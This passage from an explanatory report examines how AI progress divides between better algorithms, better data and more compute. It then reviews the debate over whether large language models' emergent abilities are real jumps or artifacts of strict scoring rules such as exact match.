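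Karpathy then added methods developed since 1989, including a different measure of error, a newer way of adjusting the parameters and small random shifts of the training images. The error rate fell to 1.6 percent with the network still about the same size. Training on about seven times as many images lowered it to 1.25 percent.

The separation is incomplete because Karpathy also trained the improved versions for more passes through the images, which took extra computation. By keeping the network small, he also left out the main benefit of faster hardware, which is making larger networks practical.

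### Estimating algorithmic progress

In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues compared hundreds of language models and concluded that the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 2.8-fold a year.

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, cite an earlier survey by Katja Grace of other kinds of programs, including those for chess, Go and physics simulation. She found that better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100 percent as much to progress as better hardware, though she considered her figures optimistic.

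Ho later collected newer estimates for language models in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Their error margins run from 1.1× to 300× a year. His own best guess is 10× a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true value lies between 2× and 50×. Unlike his 2024 estimate, this one includes the training that developers add after a model has learned to predict text.

Progress in methods is hard to estimate, partly because data on models is scarce. An estimate requires each model's release date, training compute and test performance, but companies often keep the compute secret, and tests soon become too easy to separate the best models. Some researchers fit a line through the few models that reach a given score, which has produced rates as absurd as 30,000× a year.

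Other studies fit a formula to many models at once, so their results depend on the formula. Ho's 2024 paper assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption was wrong and that the true rate of progress might be as much as nine times lower. Developers may also tune their models to the tests, which makes progress look faster than it is.

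The cost of running models gives a partial check. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given test score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. It then looked only at models that anyone can download, to reduce the effect of competition on prices, and adjusted for falling hardware costs. That left a fall of about 3× a year, which it attributed to better algorithms. This estimate covers the cost of using a model, and training might have improved at a different rate.

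If Ho's figure of a 22,000-fold gain from better methods is right, progress can be roughly divided between methods and compute. Methods would account for 4.3 powers of ten. Training compute grew about 10 million-fold over the same decade, or 7 powers of ten, so it would account for 62 percent of the total. Faster chips supplied 27 percent of the growth in compute, which would make them responsible for about a sixth of all progress. But this calculation assumes that a better method helps small and large models equally.

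### Methods that help more at larger scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They began with a small transformer and changed one component at a time to see how much training compute each improvement saved. Most reduced compute by less than half. Together, all the improvements they tested, including the move from LSTMs to transformers, made training 7.9 times as efficient, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Even with other papers' estimates for changes they had not tested, such as better data, the total stayed below 100 times, far short of 22,000.

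In experiments with LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, the transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much training compute as the transformer to reach an easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to typical 2023 compute budgets gives a factor of 352.

The change from Kaplan's recommendations to Chinchilla's, which also matters more in larger runs, contributes a factor of 3.7. All other changes contribute a combined factor of 2.6. Together, all the factors multiply to about 3,360, and in logarithms the two changes that depend on scale account for 88 percent of this total. Ho's figure of 22,000 is 6.5 times as large, and better data might explain the difference.

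These figures rely on extrapolating from LSTM runs that used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, about 100,000 times less than the 2023 compute budgets. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers have spent far less effort tuning large LSTMs than large transformers, so better settings might narrow the gap.

If the finding holds, there is no single correct way to divide the credit between methods and compute. The example below uses made-up numbers from *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026). A new method makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. Each cell shows the training compute the old method would need for the same performance.

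| | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Small run, 10²⁰ FLOP | 1 × 10²⁰ | 1.1 × 10²⁰ |
| Large run, 10²⁵ FLOP | 1 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁵ |

A developer who moves from the small run with the old method to the large run with the new one gains a factor of 400,000. If the developer adopts the new method first, it contributes a factor of 1.1, or less than 1 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. If the developer moves to the larger run first, the method contributes a factor of 4, or 11 percent. Both orders start and end with the same two models, so measuring those models alone cannot show which share to credit to the method.

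The choice of comparison also affects the measured rate of progress. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers. These models become 63 percent more efficient each year when measured against LSTMs. They are always about twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so the rate of progress by that comparison is zero.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) discusses the standard model, C = A × T, where C is capability, T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. Researchers estimate growth in A as the growth in C that remains after they account for T, much as economists estimate productivity growth. If better algorithms help only when there is enough compute, this method wrongly attributes some of the effect of compute to algorithms. In the paper's extreme alternative, better algorithms add no capability once compute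 is the limiting factor.

Davidson asks whether AI systems that took over AI research could keep accelerating progress with a fixed stock of chips. Past rates of progress would be too optimistic a guide to that case, because they benefited from growing training runs. He thinks the error is small, since AI companies probably compare their methods every few months, before compute has grown much.

In another invented example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. If the 2025 methods would need 10²⁶ FLOP to match the newer model, the new methods appear to be 3.3 times as efficient. A fairer test for Davidson's question would be to train a model with the 2026 methods and 10²⁵ FLOP. The 2025 methods might need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that model, which would make the new methods 2.5 times as efficient. His conclusion depends on a guess about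 how companies measure progress, and he asks them to publish the figures.

### Better data

Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that what researchers call algorithmic progress consists largely of better training text. Developers used to train models on loosely filtered web pages and now use carefully selected text, much of it written by other models for particular tasks. They also spend heavily on data. Surge AI, one supplier, had revenue of over $1 billion.

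In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested this idea by combining model designs and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained each combination from scratch and scored it on ten fairly easy benchmarks. In runs of 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest dataset reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and the newest design reduced it 3.7-fold.

Those two factors multiply to 44, but Patel and Han measured a joint gain of only 1.57× a year, or about 15-fold over six years, so the gains from data and design can't simply be multiplied together either. The result may not hold for frontier models. Patel and Han suspect that small models benefit more from careful filtering because they have less room for useless text, and their tests included no text written by other models.

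Gains that seem to come from better data can also depend on the compute used to produce that data. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, called the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 3 percent of the training compute, but the 3 percent excludes the compute used to train the teacher.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and the more capable GPT-5 six months later. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has not published the training compute for either model, so the comparison is uncertain.

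Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI used a smaller model for GPT-5 and put more effort into training it to reason. In this kind of training, the model works through problems step by step and a program rewards correct answers. Ho and Berg, whom Gundlach and colleagues cite, estimate that the change from conventional to reasoning models brought about the same gain as a tenfold increase in the compute used for text prediction. Reasoning models cost more to run because they write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so some of the computation has moved from training to use.

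OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b, released five years after GPT-3, took about as much compute to train but scores much higher on MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects. Epoch AI calculates from such comparisons that methods, including better data, improved by 2× to 5× a year.

These examples show that a better model doesn't always need more training compute, but not that progress could continue without it. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs with GPT-6.

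### The reply from those who credit compute

Defenders of the compute view can accept nearly all of this evidence. The transformer is a good example of the methods Sutton favored, because its advantage over the LSTM seems to grow with scale. Patel and Han interpret their own result similarly. They think better designs were valuable mainly because they allowed larger training runs, since many older designs became unstable or ran out of memory as they grew.

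Discovering such methods also takes compute. Gundlach and colleagues warn that a method whose benefit appears only at large scale may look unimpressive in a small test, so researchers without large computers could discard it. The experiments in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* were meant to sort methods by whether they depend on scale, but the researchers lacked the resources to test a full mixture-of-experts model.

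The same dispute arose in November 2026 over a study of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause and credited most of the acceleration to AI tools that help with research. According to *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, skeptics replied that Anthropic's spending on compute had grown even faster. Both may be right, because that spending pays for experiments and running the AI tools as well as for training.

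The reply supports the claim that compute was necessary, but it doesn't show that methods are just a by-product of compute. If Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation is right, a developer still using LSTMs in 2023 would have needed 352 times the training compute to match a transformer. With training compute growing 5× a year, an increase that large would take more than three and a half years.

### How to measure the shares

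A direct test would fill in the two-by-two table with real training runs. Researchers would train models using methods and datasets from several years, each at several levels of compute, and give every model the same tests. If a method saved the same proportion of compute at every level, its share of the gain would not depend on which change was counted first. If its savings grew with scale, researchers could measure how much of the gain required both the method and more compute. To find how much hardware contributed, they would also need to know what the same runs cost on chips from different years.

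Patel and Han's grid is a small version of this test. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, about two million times less than Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Only a few companies can afford the test near frontier scale, and they have reasons to keep the results private. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and one of the researchers behind the 2020 scaling laws, said the company had removed much of the evidence from METR's public report. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he explained that details of what drives the speedup are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

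## The view that large models gain abilities small ones lack

The 2022 claim that large models have emergent abilities is about whether progress comes gradually or in jumps, which is a separate question from whether compute or methods drive it. The idea behind the claim is older and comes from physics.

### Anderson's essay on physics

In *More Is Different* (1972), the physicist Philip Anderson accepted that all ordinary matter obeys the same basic laws, but denied that a scientist who knew those laws could work out everything else from them. He argued that large collections of particles behave in ways that nobody could predict by extrapolating from a few. Chemistry, for example, obeys the laws of physics, but chemists still need concepts of their own.

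Anderson's simplest example was ammonia, a pyramid-shaped molecule with a nitrogen atom above three hydrogen atoms. Quantum mechanics lets the nitrogen slip through to the other side, which turns the pyramid inside out about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, which has the same shape but weighs twice as much, flips at a tenth of that rate. Physicists had measured no flipping in phosphorus trifluoride, which is heavier still. A sugar molecule, with about 40 atoms, never flips, so chemists can treat left-handed and right-handed sugar as different substances. Anderson used the term broken symmetry for cases like this, in which a large molecule is left- or right-handed even though the laws of physics make no distinction between left and right.

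The flipping slows gradually along this series, yet sugar behaves differently in kind from ammonia. Anderson also described sudden changes, called phase transitions, which become perfectly sharp only in the limit of infinitely many particles. The most spectacular case was superconductivity, in which a metal carries current without resistance. Physicists had known all the laws needed to explain it for 30 years before anyone did so. His essay therefore covers both gradual and sudden change, and later writers on AI did not all mean the same kind.

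### From physics to language models

Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at UC Berkeley, applied Anderson's idea to AI in a series of essays in early 2022. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, quotes his definition of emergence as "qualitative changes that arise from quantitative increases in scale". Steinhardt counted both sharp and gradual changes as emergence, but used "phase transition" only for the sharp ones. One of his sharp cases was uranium, which sustains a chain reaction only above a critical mass. A gradual case was the way people take up specialized work as a society grows.

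In one of his examples from AI, cheaper storage made it practical to translate languages by statistics. Researchers had proposed the idea in 1949, but IBM published its first statistical translation model only in 1988. The model learned from 2.87 million sentences. In 2021 dollars, a gigabyte of storage cost over $100,000 in 1981 and about $9,000 by 1990.

Steinhardt also included GPT-3's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt. He dated four such shifts in AI to about 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021, and concluded that trends would break more and more often. He conceded that he might have remembered recent cases more easily. Four hand-picked cases are also too few to establish a rate.

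*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), published by a team at Anthropic in February 2022, argued that a model's loss is easier to predict than its particular skills. The team included Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who had worked on the 2020 scaling laws. The loss can fall smoothly while a single skill changes abruptly, much as the average temperature for a season is easier to predict than the temperature on one day, a comparison the paper itself makes.

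Three examples illustrate this view. In three-digit addition, GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters were right less than 1 percent of the time, the 13-billion-parameter model 8 percent, and the 175-billion-parameter model 80 percent. On the MMLU exam, where guessing gives 25 percent, Gopher models below 6 billion parameters scored under 30 percent and the 280-billion-parameter model scored 60 percent. In a less dramatic example, Google models that write short programs gained very little as they grew about a hundredfold to 68 billion parameters, then went from solving 6 percent of problems to 13 percent when their size doubled to 138 billion.

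Ganguli and colleagues thought this combination explained the industry's behavior. The predictable loss made investing in a larger model less risky, although nobody could say what that model would be able to do. They noted that an ability can also surprise developers because they discover it only when someone happens to try the right prompt. Smaller models might have had that ability too, so surprise alone does not prove that there was a jump.

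### The 2022 definition

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), a team mostly at Google, gave the standard definition in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if it "is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models".

"Not present" means the models do about as well as random guessing, which is 25 percent on a test with four choices and close to zero when the model must write out the answer. "Present" means a score well above guessing, but Wei and colleagues set no numerical cutoff. "Smaller" and "larger" refer to training compute or to parameters. Plotting scores against either measure gave curves of similar shape, because developers had usually increased both together. The team added that nobody could have predicted such an ability directly by extrapolating from the smaller models.

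CSET points out that Wei and colleagues' definition does not include suddenness or unpredictability, although they clearly had both in mind. Taken literally, it would cover any skill that improves slowly from nothing. CSET compares this to professional basketball players, who can do things they could not do at age five. In practice, Wei and colleagues left out tasks on which scores rose steadily.

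Wei and colleagues did not claim that an ability needs a fixed amount of compute. Google's PaLM model with 62 billion parameters did better than chance on 14 tasks where the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 and the largest version of LaMDA, Google's model for conversation, had not. It used slightly less training compute than GPT-3 and about half as much as LaMDA. They suggested that one reason might be PaLM's training text, which had more computer code and more languages than LaMDA's.

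### The evidence from 2022

Wei and colleagues mostly gathered results that others had published. For each task, they plotted score against training compute, with compute on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step multiplies it by the same factor. Each point was one model, a line joined models of the same family, and another line marked the score from random guessing. The main graphs covered GPT-3, LaMDA, PaLM and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla.

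One graph showed scores on a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3's score stayed near zero until the model with 13 billion parameters, which took about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP to train. LaMDA's score stayed near zero until about 68 billion parameters and five times as much compute as that GPT-3 model. These thresholds mark the first model that did clearly better than guessing, but that model may still do poorly. The GPT-3 model at the threshold got only 8 percent of three-digit addition problems right.

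The best evidence for the view may be Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than guessing when given one example in the prompt. OpenAI's researchers suspected the network's design or the way they had trained it, and proposed a different kind of model. But PaLM, which had the same basic design as GPT-3, did better than guessing once Google scaled it up from 62 to 540 billion parameters, so more scale was enough to fix the failure.

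The team also counted techniques as emergent if they helped large models but made no difference to small ones or made them worse. One is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the examples in the prompt show the reasoning steps as well as the answers. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, smaller models did no better with these examples than with ordinary ones. Wei and Tay (2022) report in *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* that a model trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP solved 57 percent of the problems when the examples included the steps. The smallest LaMDA model to benefit had 68 billion parameters.

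Some of these thresholds soon fell. Extra training on written instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at following new instructions, and only began to help at about 68 billion. Shortly afterwards, other researchers got the same improvement from an 11-billion-parameter model of a different design.

Wei and colleagues' summary table has 23 entries, three of them for MMLU, with thresholds from 40 million to 540 billion parameters. They also sorted the 210 tasks in BIG-Bench, a collection of tests contributed by many researchers. They counted 67 emergent tasks, 58 on which scores rose smoothly, 45 on which no model beat guessing, and 40 that fitted none of these patterns. Two members of the team sorted the tasks by judgment, because "near random" has no exact boundary. Arithmetic and mathematics, the source of the best-known examples, had a relatively low share of emergent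 tasks.

The team offered little explanation. They suggested that a problem with many sequential steps might need a network with enough layers to carry them out, and that answering questions of fact might need enough parameters to store the facts. They also warned that scoring rules without partial credit could hide gradual improvement.

### Logarithmic axes and missing sizes

The graphs can make a gradual rise look abrupt. Suppose a model's score in three-digit addition were proportional to its training compute, and the largest GPT-3 model scored 80 percent. The table compares the scores this rule would give with those Ganguli and colleagues reported.

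| GPT-3 model, parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Score if proportional to compute | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.25 × 10²⁰ | 0.06% | below 1% |
| 1.3 billion | 2.38 × 10²¹ | 0.6% | below 1% |
| 2.7 billion | 4.77 × 10²¹ | 1.2% | below 1% |
| 13 billion | 2.31 × 10²² | 5.9% | 8% |
| 175 billion | 3.14 × 10²³ | 80% | 80% |

The invented scores form a straight line when compute is plotted on an ordinary axis. On a logarithmic axis, they stay near the bottom while compute grows a hundredfold, then rise steeply over the last 14-fold increase. The reported scores have nearly the same shape.

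This does not prove that GPT-3's arithmetic improved in proportion to compute. OpenAI trained no GPT-3 model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so the ability could have grown steadily or appeared suddenly within that range. A logarithmic axis is also a reasonable choice, since developers increase compute by multiples and each multiple lowers the loss by a steady percentage. A forecaster who had seen only models up to 2.7 billion parameters, all scoring below 1 percent, would have struggled to tell slow growth from lasting failure.

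Most of the curves have similar gaps.

| Family | Number of sizes | Increase in training compute between the two largest |
|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 13 | 4.6× |
| GPT-3 | 8 | 14× |
| Gopher | 4 | 43× |
| Chinchilla | 4 | 66× |
| PaLM | 3 | 8.7× |

Gopher's MMLU score jumped somewhere within a 43-fold increase in compute. Only PaLM could do 42 of the 67 emergent BIG-Bench tasks, so the evidence for a rise on those tasks comes from one family of three models. LaMDA gives the strongest evidence because it has the most sizes. Its arithmetic score was near zero at 29 billion parameters and well above zero at the next size, which used about five times as much compute.

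### Two meanings of emergence

Some critics accept the graphs but object to the word "emergence". CSET distinguishes two meanings. In the study of complex systems, a system shows emergence if its overall behavior is hard to work out from its parts, as with an ant colony or a market. In this sense every ability of a language model is emergent, because programmers specify only the network's structure and the training procedure. The narrower meaning that spread after 2022 covers only abilities that appear suddenly and unpredictably as models grow. An ability can be emergent in the first sense without appearing suddenly or unpredictably, but public discussion often confused the two meanings. CSET cites a television report that AI systems were "teaching themselves" unexpected skills, a claim that neither meaning implies.

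In *Emergence*, the physicist Ross McKenzie (2025) also defines the term broadly, calling a property emergent if the whole has it and the parts do not. For example, a piece of gold is shiny, but a gold atom is not. He writes that nobody has established that suddenness or unpredictability, which scientists often associate with emergence, is necessary or sufficient for it. By this definition, a skill that improves smoothly can be as emergent as one that improves suddenly.

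Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, set a stricter condition, reserving the word "emergence" for systems that reorganize so that a simpler description can predict their behavior. An engineer, for example, can use pressure and total mass to predict how water flows, ignoring the position and speed of each molecule. The change need not be abrupt. For a language model, the equivalent would be a few internal variables that account for a skill such as addition without reference to the model's billions of parameters.

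Krakauer and colleagues would look inside the network for compressed representations that the model actually uses, or for a small internal "alphabet" in which it encodes regularities. They would also want to see the model apply what it learned on one task to different ones. A benchmark score cannot show whether a model has such representations, since the model may have memorized similar questions or found a shortcut.

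Another reason they reject the comparison with freezing water is that temperature is a single quantity, while the "scale" of a language model combines a large amount of text with billions of parameters, each of which training adjusts separately. They also would not call it emergence when a computer program fails until its last missing piece is added and then works at once.

Krakauer and colleagues mention one case that comes closer to their standard for emergence. Researchers trained a small transformer, OthelloGPT, only on legal moves in the board game Othello, and found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. That result did not involve increasing scale, and a later study claimed that the representation was a large "bag of heuristics". Krakauer and colleagues conclude that the evidence for emergence in language models is incomplete, not that emergence is absent.

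Their objection is a good reason not to call a jump in scores a phase transition, because that term suggests an internal reorganization that a score cannot show. But the scores still jump, and a developer who wants to know whether the next model will be able to break into computer systems needs a forecast, whatever the ability is called.

The philosopher Vladimír Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, also criticizes the 2022 definition by Wei and colleagues but defends the word "emergent". He argues that if developers had built only large models, nobody would know that small ones fail, so nobody could call the abilities emergent under that definition, even though the abilities themselves would be the same. He thinks they are emergent because they belong to the network as a whole and nobody can derive them from its neurons, each of which does only simple arithmetic.

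Havlík supports this by noting that neural networks are sensitive to small changes. Altering one parameter by about 10⁻¹⁰ before training can change the outcome as much as choosing all new starting values. But Kaplan's team found that runs with different random starting values end with nearly the same loss, so this sensitivity need not make a model's performance unpredictable. Havlík's definition also covers every ability of a network, including those behind the 58 BIG-Bench tasks on which scores rose smoothly. It therefore justifies using the word "emergent" but does not support the claim about jumps. In an online discussion that Havlík quotes, Wei and colleagues had defended their narrower definition by pointing out that it excludes many abilities.

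Another proposal, by Du and colleagues, keeps the narrow definition but replaces model size with loss. According to Havlík, they count an ability as emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. This definition can accommodate a model like the 62-billion-parameter PaLM, which outperformed larger models, if its loss was lower than theirs.

### Learning from the prompt

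Lu and colleagues argued in 2023 that the many emergent abilities come largely from one general skill, in-context learning, which means picking up a task from examples in the prompt. According to Havlík, they concluded that the supposed emergent abilities result from "a combination of in-context learning, model memory, and linguistic knowledge".

Many of the tests behind the list put solved examples in the prompt, including the four BIG-Bench tasks in the main graphs, which had two each. A model that unscrambles a word after seeing two solved cases may just be good at continuing a pattern, with no separate talent for unscrambling. As Krakauer and colleagues summarize the argument, larger models get predictably better at this. Dozens of apparent jumps would then be the same skill becoming good enough for one task after another.

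Some models need no examples in the prompt because their developers have trained them to follow instructions. Lu and colleagues think this training probably leads a model to use in-context learning implicitly. That extends their explanation to tests without examples, but it also makes the explanation harder to refute, because removing the examples no longer rules out in-context learning.

Havlík replies that the prompt is part of how a network works and cannot be the sole cause of what it does. He argues that nothing at the level of single neurons marks one part of the input as an example and another as the question, so the ability has to belong to the model. This is not a strong answer, because an experimenter can remove the examples and see whether the score falls without knowing anything about the neurons.

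A better reply is that attributing the jump to in-context learning still leaves the jump to be explained. Steinhardt had listed in-context learning as an emergent ability, and Wei and colleagues had defined their few-shot tasks as things a model can do with examples in the prompt, so in-context learning was already part of the ability. GPT-3 models of every size were given the same kind of addition problem, and only the largest usually solved it. If in-context learning improves smoothly with scale, as Lu and colleagues' explanation requires, something else, possibly the rule for marking answers, has to turn that smooth improvement into a sudden rise in the score.

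## The view that the jumps come from how answers are scored

A strict scoring rule can make smooth improvement look like a sudden rise. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), the Stanford computer scientists Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the jumps reported as emergent abilities came from researchers' scoring rules, while the models had improved gradually. They questioned whether the improvement was sudden and unpredictable, but did not dispute that larger models do better.

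### The arithmetic of exact match

Suppose an answer has ten tokens and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. Exact-match scoring gives credit only when all ten are right, which happens with probability p¹⁰.

| Probability that each token is right, p | Average wrong tokens per answer | Exact-match score, p¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 4 | 0.6% |
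| 0.7 | 3 | 2.8% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the model makes two fewer mistakes per answer, but its score stays below 3 percent. As p rises from 0.8 to 0.99, it again makes about two fewer mistakes, and its score rises from 11 to 90 percent.

Schaeffer and colleagues connected this to the scaling laws. If ℓ is the loss on each token of the answer, then p = e^(−ℓ), and for an answer of L tokens:

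exact match = p^L = e^(−Lℓ)

Halving the loss therefore changes the score to its square root. Starting from p = 0.5, four successive halvings raise a ten-token score from 0.1 percent to 3, 18, 42 and then 65 percent. In their simplified model, the loss is a power law with no floor, so each halving requires multiplying the number of parameters by the same factor. If the scores were plotted against parameter count on a logarithmic horizontal axis, the points would be evenly spaced along that axis, and the curve would start flat and then rise steeply.

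Small tests make the start of the curve look even flatter. A model that gets each token right with probability p = 0.5 answers about one ten-token question in a thousand correctly, so it would score zero on a 100-question test about nine times in ten.

The formula assumes that mistakes are independent, which the paper acknowledges is false. For example, one missed carry can make several digits wrong. The paper treats the formula as an approximation.

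Multiple-choice tests need a different explanation, because the answer is often a single letter. The usual rule gives full credit if the model assigns its highest probability to the right option and none otherwise. With two options, a rise in that probability from 0.49 to 0.51 takes the score on a question from 0 to 1. But a benchmark averages many questions, so its overall score jumps only if many answers switch from wrong to right at about the same model size, which the scoring rule does not guarantee.

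### Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their explanation on the GPT-3 family, because OpenAI let outsiders query four of its models, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two two-digit numbers or added two four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. When answers were scored by exact match, scores rose abruptly on problems whose answers had four or five digits.

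The team then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to add, remove or replace to correct the answer. By this measure the models improved gradually with size. The number of errors also grew roughly in proportion to the length of the answer, as the explanation predicts.

A second experiment kept exact-match scoring but used many more test questions. Even the smallest model now scored above chance. Each additional digit in the answer reduced the score by a roughly constant factor, as p^L predicts.

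The same formula applies to GPT-3's older results in three-digit addition. If every answer had four digits and the errors were independent, the model with 2.7 billion parameters would have gotten less than 32 percent of the digits right, the 13-billion model 53 percent, and the 175-billion model 95 percent. That is still a large improvement, but the 13-billion model, which got only 8 percent of the sums right, no longer looks close to failure.

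Four models are too few to establish that the improvement is smooth, especially since the largest has 26 times as many parameters as the next largest. Edit distance can also improve for reasons unrelated to arithmetic, since a model that has learned only how long the answer should be will produce answers that need fewer corrections. The larger test sets are better evidence, because exact match gives no credit for getting only the length right.

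### The scoring rules behind the BIG-Bench cases

If the jumps came from the models, they should appear under any reasonable scoring rule. Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on BIG-Bench, a collection of tasks that supplied many of the 2022 examples. For each combination of task, scoring rule and model family, they divided the total change in score by the typical change from one model size to the next. A high result means a few steps account for most of the rise. At most five of the benchmark's 39 preferred scoring rules produced any high results.

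That index only suggests a jump, so they also used a list that Jason Wei, the lead author of the 2022 paper on emergence, had compiled by hand. The cases on the list involved four of the 39 scoring rules. Two of these, exact match and the all-or-nothing rule for multiple choice, accounted for more than 92 percent of the cases.

The 92 percent is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks used each rule. If most tasks used those two rules, most of the jumps would appear under them even if scoring made no difference. The paper partly answers this objection by noting that BIG-Bench often applies several rules to one task and that the other rules showed no jumps.

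A more direct test used LaMDA, the model family with the most sizes in the 2022 evidence. The team took tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice score jumped and rescored them with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right answer.

The paper also warns that anyone who examines enough curves will find some that jump by chance. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 rules per task and about ten model families. The paper puts the number of combinations at around a million, although its figures multiply to about 88,000.

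### Making jumps on purpose

The team knew of no reports of sudden new abilities in networks that process images, so they tried to produce some by changing the scoring. They trained small networks to compress photographs and reconstruct them. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the team counted the photographs whose error was below a fixed cutoff, the number rose suddenly.

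They got the same effect with transformers that classified handwritten characters, by giving credit only when a network classified every character in a short sequence correctly. A third experiment used an older type of network and handwritten digits and required as many as ten correct answers at once.

These experiments show that a harsh scoring rule can create a jump, but the evidence that this happened in language models is limited to GPT-3 and LaMDA. The paper concludes only that some of the reported abilities appear to be mirages. The team could not query PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla, and PaLM's omission is important because it alone could do most of the emergent BIG-Bench tasks.

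In public, Schaeffer drew a broader conclusion. More than 1,000 technology leaders had recently signed an open letter that called for a six-month pause in large AI experiments and warned of models with "emergent capabilities". Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023) quotes him on artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's): "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming". Showing that would require a forecast made before the larger model existed, not a rescoring of old results.

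### When only the whole answer is useful

Wei replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that exact match often measures what people want. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591 but no more useful, and any scheme for partial credit would be arbitrary.

He is right that usefulness can change quickly even when the cause is gradual. In the ten-token example, moving from p = 0.8 to p = 0.99 raises the share of correct answers from about 11% to about 90%, which could turn a model few people would rely on into one that many might. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best scoring rule may depend on what people want. They advise researchers who prefer a strict rule to collect enough test data to measure low scores accurately.

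The main disagreement is over whether anyone could have predicted the jumps. Wei wrote that he had seen no substantial evidence that a smooth score could predict exact-match results. In 2022, Wei and colleagues had already noticed that the loss on correct answers fell in small models whose scores were still near chance, but they could not use this to forecast when the scores would rise.

Some jumps also remain when the scoring changes. Wei points to a large kink in the loss on a BIG-Bench task where the model transcribes English into phonetic symbols. This is a problem for the scoring explanation, which assumes that the loss improves smoothly and that only the strict scoring rule makes the improvement look sudden.

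His other example is weaker. He notes that scores under several partial-credit rules jump at the same model size as exact-match scores, but some of these rules are also harsh. BLEU, for instance, compares sequences of up to four words in the model's answer with those in a reference text. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that it gives a perfect three-word answer a score of zero because the answer contains no four-word sequence.

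Wei conceded that scores might rise continuously if researchers could test closely spaced model sizes. He thought the jumps would still matter, because scores below a certain model size are flat and can't be used to predict how larger models will do. More sensitive tests can show whether those scores are in fact flat. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) had a model answer the same question repeatedly until it had one or two correct answers, then estimated its success rate from the number of attempts. This method can distinguish a success rate of one in 10,000 from one in 100,000, when an ordinary test would record both as zero. It is unsuitable for multiple-choice tests, where a model guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time.

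### Tasks that stay at chance until the loss falls

The main evidence for thresholds under continuous scoring came from multiple-choice tests. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese. They saved copies of each model throughout training and tested them on 12 benchmarks. They also trained 28 smaller models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on up to 500 billion tokens. All the models used the same mix of text, tokens and basic design, so their losses were comparable.

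When the team plotted scores against loss, the results for models of different sizes fell on the same curve. A small model trained for a long time did as well as a larger one trained briefly if their losses were equal. Plotting scores against training compute gave separate curves for different model sizes on most tasks.

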